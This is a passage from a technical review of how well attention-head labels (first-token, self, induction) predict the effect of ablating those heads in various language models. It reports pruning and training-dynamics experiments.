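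The 12 scores compared included a head's average attention to the first token. The score that most often came out best was the average length of the head's output vector, divided by the average for its layer.

| Model | Heads zeroed, by first-token attention | Heads zeroed, by the best other score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
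| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

On two other tests, PIQA (about everyday physics) and WinoGrande (about what a pronoun refers to), the averages were 10.0% against 21.4% and 6.9% against 14.5%, respectively.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the alternatives, because the right-hand column uses whichever of 11 scores did best on each model. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the output-length score alone reached 7.3% and the best score 8.8%. But this bias can't explain a gap as large as the one in OLMo-2.

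A better explanation is that the sink isn't always the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show examples in which the sink is the second token in Qwen2.5-7B, two tokens in OLMo-2, and the first token in Qwen2.5-14B. First-token attention worked best in Qwen2.5-14B, which fits this explanation.

Longer prompts also dilute attention to any one token, and the MMLU prompts were about 3,000 tokens long. Selecting 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct required a first-token attention cut-off of 0.077 on MMLU, compared with 0.265 on PIQA. Many of the selected heads would not count as first-token heads under the usual cut-off of 0.3. The result is therefore stronger evidence about using first-token attention to rank all heads than about heads that give the first token most of their attention.

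The 12.2% also doesn't mean that a developer could permanently delete an eighth of the heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads separately for each question and found that a head's inactivity depends on the text. They tested only multiple-choice answers. In longer generated text, wrongly removing one head could cause an error that affects everything after it.

In Mistral-7B, Oskin left the head in place but spread the attention it would have given to sinks evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, 0 and 8, this did more harm than zeroing the head. The head kept all of its other attention, so the information it picked up from those 64 tokens must have harmed the model more than the head's normal contribution helped it. The model therefore seems to need a dormant head to stay dormant, even though removing the head may do little harm.

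This test supports the idea that a sink works as an off switch, but Oskin defines sinks so broadly that the test isn't specific to first-token heads. An even average of 64 tokens is also an unusual input for later layers, so a more natural replacement might do less harm.

### First-token heads that matter

Some heads with a first-token label are important, such as L11H14 in Pythia 410M, which also attends to the induction target. For the greater-than task in Pythia 1B, Xu chose the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the start year. Removing them lowered performance by 69 points, while removing random heads, in ten draws, did not lower it. On the usual random-token texts, three of the five are first-token heads, one is an induction head and one is unclassified.

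One of the first-token heads, L8H5, is also one of the five heads that Xu chose for variable binding, four of which have a first-token label. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. L8H5 therefore belongs to a group that Pythia 1B needs for comparing years, but it lowers accuracy when the model has to recall who lives where.

At the end of the prompt, these heads gave 0.30 to 0.40 of their attention to the right city and 0.20 to 0.34 to the wrong one, so they may just have been copying both. That would be a simpler explanation than Xu's, who thinks the heads' sink behaviour interferes with the real computation. At least half of their attention went to the two cities, so "first-token" didn't describe well where they attended on these prompts either.

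The same selection in OLMo 1B produced five first-token heads. Removing them one at a time lowered the score by 17, 10 and 6 points for three heads, raised it by 13 for a fourth and barely changed it for the fifth. Xu had considered leaving first-token heads out of such searches. Leaving them out worked in Pythia 1B, where the next five candidates helped with the task, but in OLMo 1B it would have excluded the heads that mattered.

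### Self heads

There is less evidence on self heads, and most of it is indirect. Mudarisov and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time in three models and compared the increase in prediction error with where each head attended. The table gives rank correlations, first on OpenWebText and then on WikiText. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match perfectly.

| Model | Attention to the current token | Attention to the first token |
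| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 0.43, 0.37 | −0.39, −0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.46, 0.33 | −0.50, −0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26, 0.18 | −0.31, −0.15 |

Removing a head tends to do more damage the more it attends to the current token, and less damage the more it attends to the first token. This pattern holds in all 12 cases, but it is weak. Even the correlation of 0.46 for Llama-3.2-1B accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. Depth could explain part of the relationship if heads in the earliest layers both attend more to the current token and do more damage when removed.

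The successor task is a more direct test. A head that turns "Thursday" into "Friday" needs to attend only to the current token, so self heads are natural candidates. Xu mean-ablated the five heads in each model with the highest self selectivity at the last item of the sequence.

| Model | Change after removing the selected heads | Average change over ten random draws | Standard deviation of the draws |
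| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −21.0 | 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −57.5 | 18.1 |
| OLMoE | −2 | −21.3 | 31.7 |

All three results are within about 1.3 standard deviations of their controls. In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell to zero, but all five heads were in layer 0, where removing almost any five heads does severe damage.

The Pythia 1B result isn't really about self heads, because the top choice, L3H5, gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one. It was selected because it gave the remaining tokens so little attention that 7% was large by comparison.

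A fairer test would take self heads from several layers, confirm the label on the task's own prompts, and compare them with control heads from the same layers. For now, the self label doesn't predict much about what a model loses when the head is removed.

### Heads that change label during training

Labels can also be tested over the course of training, because a head can lose its label while the model keeps the corresponding ability. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu compared the first induction heads to appear in each model with the final ones. The overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE.

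In OLMo 1B, the overlap is low only because new heads joined. The other two models also lost heads. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165× to 3× (L7H15) and from 156× to 1× (L6H1).

Xu then zeroed some of the former induction heads to see whether they still contributed to induction. In the table, the changes are in percentage points of accuracy. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the final result and the average of four to eight random controls.

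| Heads | Later label | Change when induction first appeared | Change at the end of training | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three heads in Pythia 1B | First-token | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| L10H2 in OLMoE | First-token | – | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| L6H1 in OLMoE | Duplicate-token | – | −3.1 | −5.5 |

The heads that became first-token heads no longer mattered for induction, but L6H1, which came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token, still did. OLMoE's final accuracy was about 4.8%, so removing L6H1 eliminated nearly two thirds of the correct answers. Four to eight draws give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but a z-score of −5.5 is far enough from zero to allow for some error in that estimate.

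L3H15 in OLMoE was a duplicate-token head throughout training, and its induction selectivity never rose above 1×. Yet removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with 0.48 for random heads. A search for induction heads based on attention patterns would miss it.

Xu explains this by treating the search for an earlier copy as one step of induction. That is plausible, but in the standard account previous-token heads supply the information for the match, and these experiments don't show how the duplicate-token heads contribute. Former induction heads became duplicate-token heads in only one of the three models, OLMoE, so the result could be specific to one training run.

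These first-token results seem to conflict with the result for L11H14, whose removal halves induction in Pythia 410M. This may be because L11H14 still puts about a third of its attention on the induction target, while L10H2 puts only about 7% there. A head's second-largest attention target can predict its importance better than its label does.

### Pruning by label

If a head's label reflects its importance, the label should help developers choose which heads to delete. Mudarisov and colleagues tested this with their three classes, Retriever (self), Mixer (first-token) and Reset (other). On one set of texts, they removed each head alone and measured the damage. They ranked the classes by average damage and the heads within each class by individual damage. They then deleted the lowest-ranked heads, the same number in every layer, and measured the increase in prediction error on other texts.

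In Llama-2-7B, the method did best when most heads were kept, but simpler rankings could beat it when more heads were removed. These included rankings by the size of a head's weights, by how spread out its attention was and by how much it attended to the current token. In Mistral-7B, several simple rankings, and even random removal, did as well or better at intermediate levels of removal.

The experiment also can't isolate what the labels add, because the ranking already uses the damage from removing each head, and the baselines don't include a ranking by that damage alone. Grouping heads by class could even work worse than ranking by damage alone, since it can keep a useless head in an important class and remove a useful head from another.

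A class average can mislead when one head matters far more than the rest, as in Gemma-7B. Removing L0H12 raised the prediction error by 79.78, while removing any other single head raised it by at most 1.68. Without L0H12, the model does far worse than guessing evenly among its roughly 256,000 tokens, which would give an error of about 12.5. When Mudarisov and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the heads, the error rose by 113 to 233 if L0H12 was among them and mostly by 0.4 to 8.1 if it wasn't.

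Removing the median Reset head in Gemma-7B does almost no damage, but Mudarisov and colleagues had to exempt one Reset head, L0H12, from deletion to get a meaningful comparison. They recommend combining labels with tests of individual heads.

### What a label supports

A well-measured label supports a claim about where a head attends on a particular kind of text. Thornton's experiment with fixed patterns in GPT-2 small suggests that, for the strongest heads, a pattern based on the label can replace the measured one. The label does not show what the head copies or whether later layers use it, so any claim about what the head does is still a hypothesis.

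Some labels suggest better hypotheses than others. "Previous-token" suggests a specific role in induction, and removing these heads had the expected effect in all three models, though the controls were weak. "First-token" suggests that a head is mostly dormant on the texts tested, but there is reason to doubt this if the head has another sizeable target. "Self" doesn't yet suggest any particular role.

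Testing such a hypothesis means choosing a task, checking the label on that task's prompts, and removing the heads one at a time and together. About ten random draws of heads from the same layers would be a reasonable control. The result would apply only to that model and task, since removing heads with the same label had very different effects elsewhere.
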